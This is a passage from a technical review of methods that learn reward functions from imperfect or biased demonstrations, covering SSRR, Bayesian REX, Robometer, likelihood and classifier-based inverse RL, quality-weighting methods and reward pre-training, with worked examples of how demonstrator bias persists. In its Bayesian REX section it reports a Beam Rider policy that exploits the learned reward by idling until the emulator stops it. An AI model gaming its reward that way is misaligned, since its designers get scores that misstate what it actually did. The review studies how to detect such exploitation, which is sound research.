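2. The program fits an S-shaped curve to these scores. The curve has four adjustable numbers, which set its height, vertical position, horizontal position and slope. It smooths out erratic scores from the rough reward.
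3. A new network learns a reward whose total over each trajectory matches the curve's value at that trajectory's noise level. Its loss is the squared difference between the two.

The S-shape came from observation. Across five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, an S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation in return as noise increased, while the evenly spaced scores that D-REX implies explained 81.2%. The paper also uses a variant called Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during adversarial training to make the rough reward more reliable on noisy behaviour.

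SSRR's learned rewards correlated with the intended reward at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, respectively. The paper's introduction compares these with 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621 for D-REX, but the detailed results are less clear-cut.

| Task | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL data | D-REX, as given in the introduction | D-REX with its own cloned data | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
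| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.854 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.797 | −0.023 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.199 |

D-REX as originally designed learned nothing useful on Hopper, and the 0.797 figure comes from running it on data from ordinary adversarial training. Most of the improvement on Hopper came from better trajectories, since D-REX reaches 0.880 when it uses the same data as SSRR. On Ant, the improvement came from the curve.

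Policies trained on the SSRR rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, however, the researchers trained five rewards and used the one that correlated best with the intended reward, which a designer could not do without knowing the intended reward.

The table-tennis robot from the first section learned its stroke with SSRR after a person guided its arm by hand through five deliberately mediocre topspin strokes. The SSRR policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy from adversarial training alone.

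The evidence for its 40% gain in topspin is less direct than that for its faster returns. The researchers judged spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose about 14%, from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared. Gravity and air resistance also affect this acceleration, so the spin itself could have risen by more than 14%.

SSRR corrects the spacing of the ranking, but it has no independent evidence of which end is better. Its rough reward comes from training that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from other behaviour, so in the two-route example it would probably score the habitual route higher. The fitted curve would then fall with noise even though the true returns rise. The curve experiments did not test this case, because they added noise to agents that had already learned to do the task well.

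### How certain the learner is

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR each use a single reward estimate, or an average of several, and don't give the probability that the estimate is wrong. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which instead draws many candidate rewards from the probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives once the rankings are known.

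Earlier Bayesian methods were too slow for video games because scoring each candidate reward function meant solving the task under it, which can take more than ten hours for an Atari game. Bayesian REX avoids this by scoring candidates with the Bradley-Terry rule, which needs only the candidate's total reward on each stored trajectory. It first trains a network to summarise each game frame in 64 numbers, using the rankings and other tasks such as predicting the next frame. It then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so each candidate is a set of weights. With 66 rankings, a laptop produced 100,000 candidates in about five minutes.

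The candidate rewards can also be used to evaluate a policy. The program runs the policy to find its average total for each of the 64 numbers, then calculates the policy's return under every candidate reward. The mean of these returns is the predicted return, and their 5th percentile serves as a cautious lower bound.

On Beam Rider, the lower bound helped identify a policy that exploited the learned reward. The policy did nothing and survived until the emulator stopped it after almost 100,000 steps. Its predicted mean return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best partly trained agent, although its true score was 0. Its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the partly trained agent. The idle policy's predicted return varied widely across the candidate reward functions because the demonstrations contained nothing like it.

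The same test was misleading on Breakout. A policy that scored 401 had a lower bound of −370, while a policy that never released the ball and scored 0 had a lower bound of 1. The good policy looked riskier because it was far better than any demonstration, the best of which scored 32. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of each policy to the ranking, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. This changed the lower bounds to 289 and −13.5, respectively. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that it is unlike the demonstrations, and the researchers needed the added rankings to tell which.

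Such bounds depend on accurate rankings and useful features, as the paper acknowledges. They do not protect against a biased ranking, because every candidate has to fit the same labels. In the two-route example, more rankings by noise level would make the candidates more consistent in scoring the habitual route higher, and the lower bound for taking it would rise.

### Which methods need the environment

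A reward is learned offline if all its training data exists before the new agent acts. T-REX meets this condition when someone ranks stored recordings, and Bayesian REX meets it when it learns a reward from a stored ranking. Bayesian REX runs a policy to calculate that policy's lower bound only after the reward is learned, so this step doesn't break the condition. For Breakout, however, the two added recordings came from new policies, so the corrected reward was no longer purely offline.

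D-REX does not meet the condition, because it has to run the cloned policy in the environment to create its ranked trajectories. SSRR is further from meeting it, because its adversarial training needs repeated interaction before the noisy rollouts begin. Both learn the reward before training the final policy, so they count as pre-training in a loose sense. But on a physical robot, both methods require letting a deliberately disrupted policy move the machine. For the table-tennis robot, the researchers added smooth disturbances to the joint speeds at eight noise levels.

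### Comparisons on large, mixed-quality robot data

These methods date from 2019 and 2020, and each reward they learned covered a single game or robot task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies trajectory comparisons on a much larger scale. Its reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and estimates for each frame how much of the task is complete. The model starts from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, already trained on images and text. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and include many failed attempts.

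Failures are difficult to use because they have no obvious progress labels. In a successful recording, a program can label progress as rising evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed one, the robot may pick up an object, drop it and start again, and labelling every frame by hand would be expensive. It is much easier to say that the failure is worse than a success. Robometer therefore adds three losses together:

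- A progress loss compares the predicted progress in each frame with its label, where there is one.
- A preference loss measures how well the model picks the video that better carries out the instruction.
- A success loss measures how well the model recognises the frames in which the task is complete.

Robometer uses comparisons less directly than T-REX, which computes the probability of preferring a trajectory directly from its total reward. Robometer makes the comparison with a separate output, so the preference loss affects the progress estimates only through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

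Robometer meets the offline condition because its comparisons need no new human judgements or robot runs. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores. Others pair videos of different tasks, with the one that matches the instruction labelled as better. The rest pair a successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The model receives the same number of frames from each video, which prevents it from using length as a sign of quality, the shortcut that caused problems in the Atari games.

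Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well its final rewards ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Robometer scored 0.64, and RoboReward-4B, the strongest earlier model on this measure, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so part of its lead comes from its larger dataset.

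Removing parts of the training shows more clearly what each part contributes. With the progress loss alone, the ordering score was 0.31. Adding comparisons that used no failed recordings raised it to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. With the same additions, the average gap between the final rewards of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then to 0.32. The model's score for predicting steady progress in successful videos, measured on a similar scale, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test restricted to successful demonstrations would have missed most of the benefit.

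The better rewards also helped train real robots. Liang and colleagues started with a robot policy that succeeded at a task 20% of the time and improved it by online reinforcement learning, using Robometer to provide the rewards and decide when the task was complete. After at most 45 minutes, the policy succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% when RoboReward provided the rewards. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the 85% and 55% rates represent 17 and 11 successes.

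Robometer's comparisons mostly teach the difference between success and failure, which does not by itself remove a demonstrator's bias. Every expert recording has a final progress label of 1, whichever route the demonstrator took. If a habit appears in most of the successful recordings and does not prevent success, these labels do not mark it as a flaw. For example, recordings of a driver who always takes the long road to work would count as complete successes.

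## Rewards learned by likelihood or by contrast with other data

Rankings take effort to collect, and a program that generates them from noise can get them backwards. Likelihood and contrast methods don't need rankings. Likelihood methods look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Contrast methods train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from other recordings and use its output as the reward. Both infer what people want from how often they do it, so both can reward common errors.

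### The reward that best predicts the recorded actions

The simplest likelihood-based reward, covered in the next section, is the log-probability that a cloned policy assigns to each action. A fuller approach searches over reward functions. It computes how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave under each candidate and keeps the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Predicting behaviour under a candidate reward requires knowing where each action leads, but an offline learner cannot try actions out. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, instead use a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their method, offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (Offline ML-IRL), needs the expert's demonstrations and a larger set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and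 the state that followed. These transitions can come from behaviour of any quality. The method has four steps.

1. Several copies of the world model learn from the transitions. Each copy predicts a most likely next state and a spread around it.
2. The program sets a penalty for each state and action, which is larger where the predictions are less certain. One common choice is the widest spread that any copy predicts.
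3. A policy improves slightly inside the world model. It maximises the current reward minus the penalty, plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.
4. The program runs this policy in the world model and compares the result with an expert trajectory. It raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy did, then returns to step 3.

The penalty matters because a world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its data. If no recording shows the robot in the rug task driving into a wall, the model might predict that the robot would pass through it to the goal. The policy would then take this imaginary shortcut, and step 4 would adjust the reward to discourage something that cannot happen.

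Zeng and colleagues proved that the transitions only need to cover the states and actions that the expert visits. Halving the allowed error in the likelihood takes about four times as many transitions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the expert is soft-optimal for some such reward, the final policy is also very likely to be close to the expert's. Such a policy also has any of the expert's bad habits that some reward can explain.

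In tests on three simulated robots, Offline ML-IRL learned from 5,000 expert demonstrations and transitions of varying quality. On HalfCheetah, its policy had a return of 11,231 when the transitions included expert behaviour and 7,641 when they were all of medium quality, compared with 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for behavioural cloning. Offline ML-IRL beat cloning and two other offline methods on all six HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, but it did not come first on any of the three Hopper datasets. None of its policies matched the expert's average return.

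The learned reward can be reused, at least on new data for the same robot. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward with one dataset and used it to label the transitions in another. A policy trained offline on those labels did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the second dataset.

### Learning a reward without a policy

Park (2025) argues in *BiCQL-ML* that the world model and repeated policy updates make Offline ML-IRL complicated and hard to scale. BiCQL-ML drops both and learns only a reward and an estimate of the action values Q(s, a), alternating between updates to each.

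It updates the values with conservative Q-learning, which fits Q to the current reward while lowering the values of actions in general and raising those of recorded actions. Like the penalty in Offline ML-IRL, this prevents an unfamiliar action from getting a high value just because no data contradict it.

Updating the reward is less straightforward. The likelihood of the recorded actions depends on Q, which stays fixed during this step, so changing the reward has no effect on the likelihood. BiCQL-ML instead moves the reward towards

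Q(s, a) − γ · V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, calculated from the values of the actions available there. Q counts all the reward from this step onwards and V counts the reward after it, so the difference is what Q implies this one step is worth.

Suppose the current reward for a step is 1, the next state is worth 5 and γ is 1. If Q fits the reward exactly, it equals 6, and subtracting the next state's value leaves the reward at 1. If conservative Q-learning raises Q to 6.5 because the action is in the data, the reward becomes 1.5.

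Park assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert and gives a proof that, under the learned reward, no policy earns more than the expert's. If the demonstrator is biased, a reward with this property inherits the bias. The proof also fits poorly with the assumption, because it implies that all the actions the expert takes in a state are equally good, whereas a Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes worse ones.

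Park tested the method on four simulated robots with one or ten expert trajectories, training a new policy in the simulator on each frozen reward. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of the robots, but one of these methods did slightly better on HalfCheetah. The paper reports these results only as graphs and does not compare the method with Offline ML-IRL. The tests included no poor demonstrations, so they provide evidence only about learning from a few good ones.

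### A classifier as the reward

Contrast methods learn a reward by comparing demonstrations with other data, without having to predict how a demonstrator would behave under each candidate reward. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), which uses a small set of demonstrations and a large set of unlabelled recordings of mixed quality. A neural network gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores of states in the demonstrations and lowers those of states in the unlabelled recordings. The scores then serve as rewards for training a policy offline on all the stored data.

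If something appears in a share p of the demonstrations and a share q of the comparison data, and both sets count equally, the loss is lowest when its score is

R = p / (p + q)

The log-odds of this score, ln(R / (1 − R)), equal ln(p / q). ORIL uses R as the reward, while some other contrast methods use the log-odds. A later section covers similar rewards for text.

Suppose the operators of a robot arm knock over a block in 30% of the demonstrations, and the same mistake appears in 10% of the comparison data. The mistake scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and its reward is the log-ratio ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10. The correct move appears in the other 70% of the demonstrations and 90% of the comparison data, so its reward is ln(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25. If the rest of the task is the same either way, a policy that optimises this reward knocks the block over every time, although the mistake is absent from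 most demonstrations.

A likelihood method that uses only the demonstrations does better here. It assigns the correct move a reward ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 higher than the mistake's, and ranks the mistake higher only if more than half of the demonstrations contain it. The result of a contrast method can change with the comparison data, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

| Share of comparison data with the mistake | Log-ratio for the mistake | Log-ratio for the correct move |
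|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.69 | 0.56 |

The classifier penalises the mistake only if it is more common in the comparison data than in the demonstrations.

### Good behaviour in the unlabelled data

Unlabelled recordings often include successes. For the robot-arm tests, Żołna and colleagues used about one in 16 successful recordings as demonstrations and left the rest unlabelled. Ordinary training then lowers the scores of all those unlabelled successes. A large network can even memorise the few demonstrations, scoring them 1 and everything else 0, including recordings that show the same behaviour.

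Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this by estimating the loss on failures without having any labelled failures. It assumes that a share η of the unlabelled recordings are successes and that these resemble the demonstrations. Then

(1 − η) · (loss on failures) = (loss on unlabelled data) − η · (loss on demonstrations if labelled as failures)

For example, a finished stack of blocks might appear in every demonstration and in a quarter of the unlabelled recordings. The ordinary loss is lowest when the stack scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. With η = 0.25, the correction cancels the part of the loss that comes from unlabelled successes, and the score that minimises the loss rises to 1. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 in all their tests, although only about a quarter of their robot-arm recordings were successful.

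They also tried a correction called TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), which uses the first 10 observations of each recording, before the robot has done anything meaningful. If the classifier scores these early observations higher when they come from demonstrations, it must be using an irrelevant clue, so training reverses the loss on them.

Neither correction removes a demonstrator's mistakes, because both treat every demonstration as a success. In the example with the knocked-over block, positive-unlabelled learning with η = 0.25 still gives the mistake a score of 0.75, and it lowers the score of the correct move from 0.44 to 0.19.

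ORIL scored 20% to 100% higher than cloning on the four robot-arm tasks. On a block-sliding task, it scored 214, compared with 181 for cloning the demonstrations and 312 for a policy trained on the true reward. Without either correction, ORIL scored 173. Giving every demonstration state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0 scored 58. On nine other control tasks, ORIL beat cloning on five, roughly matched it on three and did worse on one.

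*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) describes ORIL as learning the reward while it trains the agent, but Żołna and colleagues report that training the reward first works about as well, so ORIL can also be used to pre-train a reward. That reward is reusable in principle, since the network can score any new state. The experiments provide little evidence on biased demonstrators, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the demonstrations.

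### Weighting the data by its quality

Offline ML-IRL, BiCQL-ML and ORIL treat all their demonstrations as equally good. Other methods estimate quality and give better data more influence, but they need different information to do so.

LERP, the method that Huo and colleagues developed, needs no human judgement of quality. Like D-REX, it runs a cloned policy with different amounts of noise and assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. It also takes account of how far apart two noise levels are, by dividing the difference between the two predicted returns by

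√(ln ε₁ − ln ε₂)

where ε₁ is the higher noise level. For the learner to be 90% confident which trajectory is better, the predicted returns have to differ by 1.8 if the noise levels are 5% and 10%, and by 3.8 if they are 5% and 95%. A small difference in noise therefore no longer forces a large difference in reward.

LERP produces a reusable reward, but it has to run the noisy policy in the environment first. Its policies earned the highest return on 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and on average they beat the best demonstration by 86%. However, a high return did not always mean the reward was reliable. On Hopper, LERP's policy earned 2,809, compared with 1,541 for D-REX, yet its reward correlated at −0.62 with the true returns of recordings from a more capable agent. A new policy trained on that reward might therefore do badly. LERP's theory also assumes that a demonstrator's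 errors are random and independent, which rules out systematic bias.

*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) requires much more information, because someone has to sort all the demonstrations by expertise, for example into treatment decisions by specialists, experienced general practitioners and less experienced ones. SPRINQL then learns a reference reward with the Bradley-Terry rule, so that trajectories from more expert groups have higher total reward. Each group's weight is proportional to its average reference reward, so averages of 6, 3 and 1 give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Finally, SPRINQL learns action values whose policy imitates the weighted mixture of groups, while keeping the implied reward close to the reference.

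SPRINQL produces a policy and a reusable reward. BiCQL-ML's formula recovers the reward from the action values. On six simulated robot tasks, SPRINQL's policies scored 67.7 on average, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert about 100. The next best method, a version of cloning that used SPRINQL's weights, scored 15.4. Hoang and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the recovered and true rewards.

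The poorer demonstrations were made by adding random noise to an expert's actions, so each group contained the same expert's behaviour with a different amount of noise. The reference reward is designed to score every step in the expert group above any step that appears only in a lower group. It would therefore score an expert's bad habit above a better alternative that only a novice had demonstrated.

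LEOS-IL, the method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), requires knowing who made each recording but not how skilled that person is. It assumes that everyone mixes the same good policy with the same poor one in different proportions. Suppose a skilled person follows the good policy 90% of the time, a novice 10% of the time, and both supply equal amounts of data. A step that only the good policy takes then has a 90% chance of coming from the skilled person. A classifier that predicts who took a step can therefore also estimate how good the step is.

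Since the skill levels are unknown, the program starts with random guesses and trains a scoring network on them. It then re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their steps that the network scores above 0.5, and repeats the process. The data alone cannot show which policy is the good one, so an expert checks the labels of up to five steps, and the program reverses all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong. Checking one step worked about as well as checking five.

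The scoring network then provides the reward for online training and keeps learning from the agent's behaviour throughout. Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators, whose data mixed steps from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. When the share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the agent earned 6,085 on Ant, while the best competing method without quality labels earned 1,744. When the shares were all between 5% and 15%, the agent still earned 5,932.

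In that harder test, the pre-trained scores alone were poor. Across the four robots, only 43% to 79% of the steps marked as good were actually good. Online refinement raised this to between 88% and almost 100%.

Refinement also makes the reward harder to reuse. It treats the agent's own steps as poor even after the agent has become good, so the scores eventually become unreliable. Pan and colleagues therefore stop relabelling the demonstrations once the labels settle. Without this rule, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 in the easier test. They evaluated the reward through the agent trained alongside it, so their results do not show whether a new policy could learn from the final reward.

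### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

The table compares what the six methods need and produce.

| Method | Information about quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL | Which recordings come from an expert | Reward and policy |
| BiCQL-ML | Which recordings come from an expert | Reward and action values |
| ORIL | Which recordings are successful demonstrations | Reward and policy |
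| LERP | None from people, but noise must make behaviour worse | Reward, then a policy trained on it |
| SPRINQL | The expertise level behind every recording | Policy, and a reward calculated from action values |
| LEOS-IL | Who made each recording, and one to five expert checks | Policy, and a reward refined alongside it |

All six methods infer how good an action is from how often it appears. Offline ML-IRL and BiCQL-ML favour actions that demonstrators take more often than the alternatives. ORIL favours behaviour that is more common in the demonstrations than elsewhere, and LERP favours behaviour that becomes rarer as noise increases. SPRINQL and LEOS-IL favour behaviour that is more common among better demonstrators. None of these differences in frequency reveals an error that most demonstrators share.

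Suppose 80% of drivers take the long road to work because they wrongly believe that the short one is closed, and good drivers are as likely to believe this as poor ones. A likelihood method infers an advantage of 1.39 for the long road, as in the earlier 80/20 example. If 40% of the trips in the comparison data use the long road, a contrast method gives the long road a log-ratio of ln 2 = 0.69 and the short road −1.10. LEOS-IL looks for differences between people, but the choice of road is unrelated to a driver's skill, so an accurate classifier scores both roads 0.5 and does not penalise the mistake.

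None of the six papers tested this case. Their demonstrations came from strong or partly trained agents, from recordings selected by the true reward, or from experts whose actions the researchers had randomly altered. LEOS-IL's tests included a consistently poor policy, but the demonstrators followed it to different degrees, and the method uses those differences to identify it.

If a designer knows from another source that the short road is open, they can correct a contrast method by adding comparison recordings in which more than 80% of drivers take the long road. The classifier would then give the long road a negative log-ratio and the short road a positive one.

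## How a pre-trained reward shapes the policy trained on it

A designer who knows that the short road is open can correct the learned reward before training begins. If nobody does, the agent starts training on a reward that favours the long road. This initial reward can have lasting effects, because a reinforcement learning agent's current policy determines what data it collects next.

### From the initial reward to human feedback

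The initial reward determines which behaviour the agent reinforces. Suppose a cloned policy makes the correct move 80% of the time. In the type of update Xu and colleagues analyse, the new probability of a move is proportional to its old probability times exp(η · Q), where Q is the move's value under the current reward and η is a step size, set to 1 here. If the reward starts out random and Q is 2 higher for the wrong move than for the correct one, one update cuts the probability of the correct move from 80% to 35%. If the reward is pre-trained and Q is 1.39 higher for the correct move, the same update raises its probability to 94%.

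The updated policy then determines which states the agent visits. A robot that needs ten correct moves in a row to reach a drawer handle succeeds in more than half of its attempts if each move is 94% reliable. If each move is only 35% reliable, it succeeds about once in 35,000 attempts, so it collects almost no data about the handle.

When people guide the training, the states the robot visits also limit what they can judge. They usually compare short clips of the robot's behaviour, so they cannot teach it that opening the drawer is good if no clip shows it near the drawer.

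### Starting with poor behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), pre-trains a reward function on poor data labelled with the minimum reward. In their main experiments, the data are 50,000 transitions from a policy that acts at random. SDP also puts these transitions in the agent's replay buffer, the store of experience it learns from, and lets the agent act and train briefly.

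People start comparing clips only after this, and the clips come from the agent's new experience. On a door-opening task, the agent's states had by then moved away from those of the random policy. People therefore don't use their limited comparisons on behaviour that already has a low label.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods of learning from preferences and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks. A program supplied the preferences using the true reward. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 pairs of method and task. For example, on a walking task with 100 preferences, an agent trained with PEBBLE, the method on which the other three are built, earned 174 without SDP and 490 with it. The methods without SDP also had the random data, so the improvement came from how SDP labelled and used the data.

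In the other 13 comparisons, Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference, and they report that SDP never significantly harmed performance. This is limited evidence of safety because each average comes from only five runs, and the published p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. On a door-locking task, adding SDP to the RUNE method lowered the average success rate from 62% to 40%. The runs varied enough that this drop could be due to chance, but that variation could also hide real harm.

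Sixteen people also tested SDP on two simpler tasks. Seven judged a swinging pendulum and 12 judged a pole on a cart, with three doing both. Each person guided one run with SDP and one with PEBBLE alone, with a limit of 40 preferences for the pendulum and 48 for the cart. On each task, SDP did significantly better in either final performance or learning speed.

The participants received written advice on what to prefer, such as the clip in which the pole swings higher. The study is therefore a good test of whether people can supply the feedback, but it shows little about the effects of biased judgement.

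### When the poor data contain good steps

SDP mislabels any step whose true reward is above the minimum. Muslimani and Taylor therefore define suitable data as trajectories in which every step earns close to the minimum. They measured the true rewards of random behaviour on several of their tasks and found them close to zero, the value SDP assigns. A designer without access to the true reward has to guess which data meet this condition.

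Muslimani and Taylor also tried data from partly trained policies for related tasks, such as standing data for a walking task. These policies earned about 15% to 20% of a fully trained policy's score on the related task, and SDP worked about as well with their data as with random data. When they used data from a fully trained agent on a running task, SDP failed. They did not test mixtures with a known share of good and poor steps, so the point at which SDP stops helping is unknown.

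The labelling rule suggests how such a mixture could cause harm. If a robot approaches a drawer, grips the handle and then lets go, SDP labels all three steps with the minimum reward. A model that fits these labels scores the approach as low as the release, whether good steps make up 5% of the data or 50%. The agent then has no reason to repeat the approach, and people may see few clips in which the robot gets near the handle.

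Later feedback can correct the reward model, but the rewards already stored in the replay buffer also need updating. The preference methods recalculate them whenever the model changes. When Muslimani and Taylor left the random data labelled with zero reward throughout training, performance got worse.

SDP gives every transition the same label, but the content of the data still matters. Pre-training on 50,000 random inputs labelled zero gave significantly worse final performance than pre-training on real transitions. SDP therefore teaches the reward model which real states and actions to score low, as well as starting it at a low value. A good step in the data can do damage because the model learns to score it low too.

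### Starting with an expert's actions

SDP trains the reward model to give poor behaviour low scores, whereas CoPT-AIL, developed by Xu and colleagues, uses expert demonstrations to teach it what to score high. CoPT-AIL clones the expert, uses the clone as both the starting policy and the starting reward, and then refines both through adversarial imitation learning.

The case for pre-training the reward comes from a bound on the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's, both measured by the intended reward. Averaged over K rounds of online training, the gap is at most

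(reward error) / K + (policy error) / (η · K) + (error from having few demonstrations) + (error from the step size)

The policy error measures how far the starting policy's action probabilities are from the expert's, in the states the expert visits. Cloning reduces it. The reward error is

(expert's lead over the starting policy under the intended reward) − (expert's lead under the initial reward)

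Suppose the expert earns 10 and the cloned policy earns 8, so the true difference is 2. If a random initial reward scores the expert 3 below the cloned policy, the reward error is 2 − (−3) = 5. This error adds 0.5 to the bound after 10 rounds but only 0.05 after 100. A bad initial reward does the most damage when online experience is scarce, which is when pre-training is supposed to help.

### Why a log-probability can act as a reward

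CoPT-AIL sets the initial reward to ln π(a|s), where π is the cloned policy. Actions the expert takes often score close to zero, and rare actions get large negative scores. If the expert is soft-optimal, this reward is a shaped version of the intended reward.

Let r be the intended reward, and let E[V(s′)] be the average value of the next state. A soft-optimal expert with β = 1 satisfies three equations:

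Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln [sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b))]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The logarithm of the third equation is ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the right-hand side of the first equation gives

ln π(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with potential V and γ = 1, and V is zero after the final step. Using the expert's log-probabilities as the reward therefore preserves the difference in return between any two policies.

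For the 80/20 demonstrator, if A is worth 1.39 and B is worth 0, the value of the state is ln(e^1.39 + e^0) = ln 5 = 1.61. The log-probabilities of choosing A and B are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. Each is 1.61 below the intended reward, so the gap between A and B is still 1.39.

The derivation assumes a soft-optimal expert, whose V includes the bonus for keeping later choices random. If the expert instead expects to make the best choice every time, as in the definition of Q in the first section, the two value terms come from different formulas and do not cancel exactly.

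The cloned policy also only approximates the expert. A clone is unreliable when it acts because its errors compound, but the reward evaluates one action at a time. Xu and colleagues argue that the reward therefore stays accurate near the states the expert visited. This argument does not cover unfamiliar states.

### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, pre-training reduces the reward-error term in the bound to roughly

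C · S · A · H² / (K · N)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in the task, and N is the number of demonstrations. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. C describes coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states, between how often the cloned policy visits a state and how often the expert does. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the term, but a clone that strays into states the expert rarely visits makes C large and the guarantee weak.

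The resulting bound is better than the one for adversarial imitation without pre-training when N exceeds about C · √(S · A · H² / K). With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 100 online rounds and C = 2, the threshold is about 40 demonstrations, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, not to neural networks. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, it measures success by closeness to the expert, so it is of little use when the expert performs poorly.

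### Tests with well-trained experts

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, including walking, hopping and balancing a pole. For each task, they trained an expert agent on the true reward for one million or three million steps and recorded 10 or 20 demonstrations from it. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks. On four, it came close to the expert's performance with much less online experience.

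The researchers also compared CoPT-AIL with a version that had no pre-training and one that pre-trained only the policy. Pre-training only the policy led to learning about as fast as with no pre-training, and made training unstable on two tasks. Pre-training both the policy and the reward, as CoPT-AIL does, made learning faster and more stable. This supports the claim that the initial reward matters, although the researchers did not test a version that pre-trained only the reward.

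Two earlier methods also pre-train a reward for imitation. According to Xu and colleagues, CSIL (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) learns a reward under which the cloned policy is optimal, and OLLIE (Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses extra recordings to approximate the reward that adversarial imitation learning would produce. CSIL is therefore closer to CoPT-AIL, while OLLIE resembles the contrast methods in the previous section.

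In Xu and colleagues' tests, CoPT-AIL did at least as well as OLLIE. However, they ran OLLIE without extra recordings to give both methods the same data, so the result doesn't show which is better when such recordings are available. They did not test CSIL.

### How noise disappears and bias hardens

The experts in these tests had learned their tasks well, so their most common actions were usually good. When the demonstrator is flawed, a reward based on its log-probabilities can favor the wrong action. The effect on the policy depends on how strongly training encourages randomness.

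Some reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability p(a) in a one-step task, and its reward is ln π(a). With the full bonus, training maximises

[sum over actions of p(a) · ln π(a)] − [sum over actions of p(a) · ln p(a)]

This equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and π. The divergence is zero when p and π are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π itself. If the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time, the trained agent does too. In a longer task, each step adds a term of the same kind, so training still returns π.

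If the bonus has weight τ instead of 1, the best one-step policy is proportional to π(a)^(1/τ), so a smaller weight makes the most common action even more common.

| Weight of the entropy bonus (τ) | How often the agent picks A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

Xu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their experiments. With a frozen reward, that weight would make the agent in this example pick A almost every time.

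Training without the bonus produces an agent that always picks A. This helps if the demonstrator picked B only through random slips, but hurts if B was better and the demonstrator usually picked A out of bias. In the first case, if A is better by 1.39, the demonstrator loses 0.28 per choice on average and the agent loses nothing. In the second, if B is better by 0.61 and the bias towards A is 2, the demonstrator loses 0.49 per choice on average and the agent loses 0.61.

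In longer tasks, the agent does not always pick the demonstrator's most common action, because it maximises the total log-probability over all steps. Suppose a demonstrator turns left 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two doors, and turns right 40% of the time, where there is only one door. The total is ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = −1.20 for going left through either door and ln 0.4 + ln 1 = −0.92 for going right, so an agent without an entropy bonus turns right.

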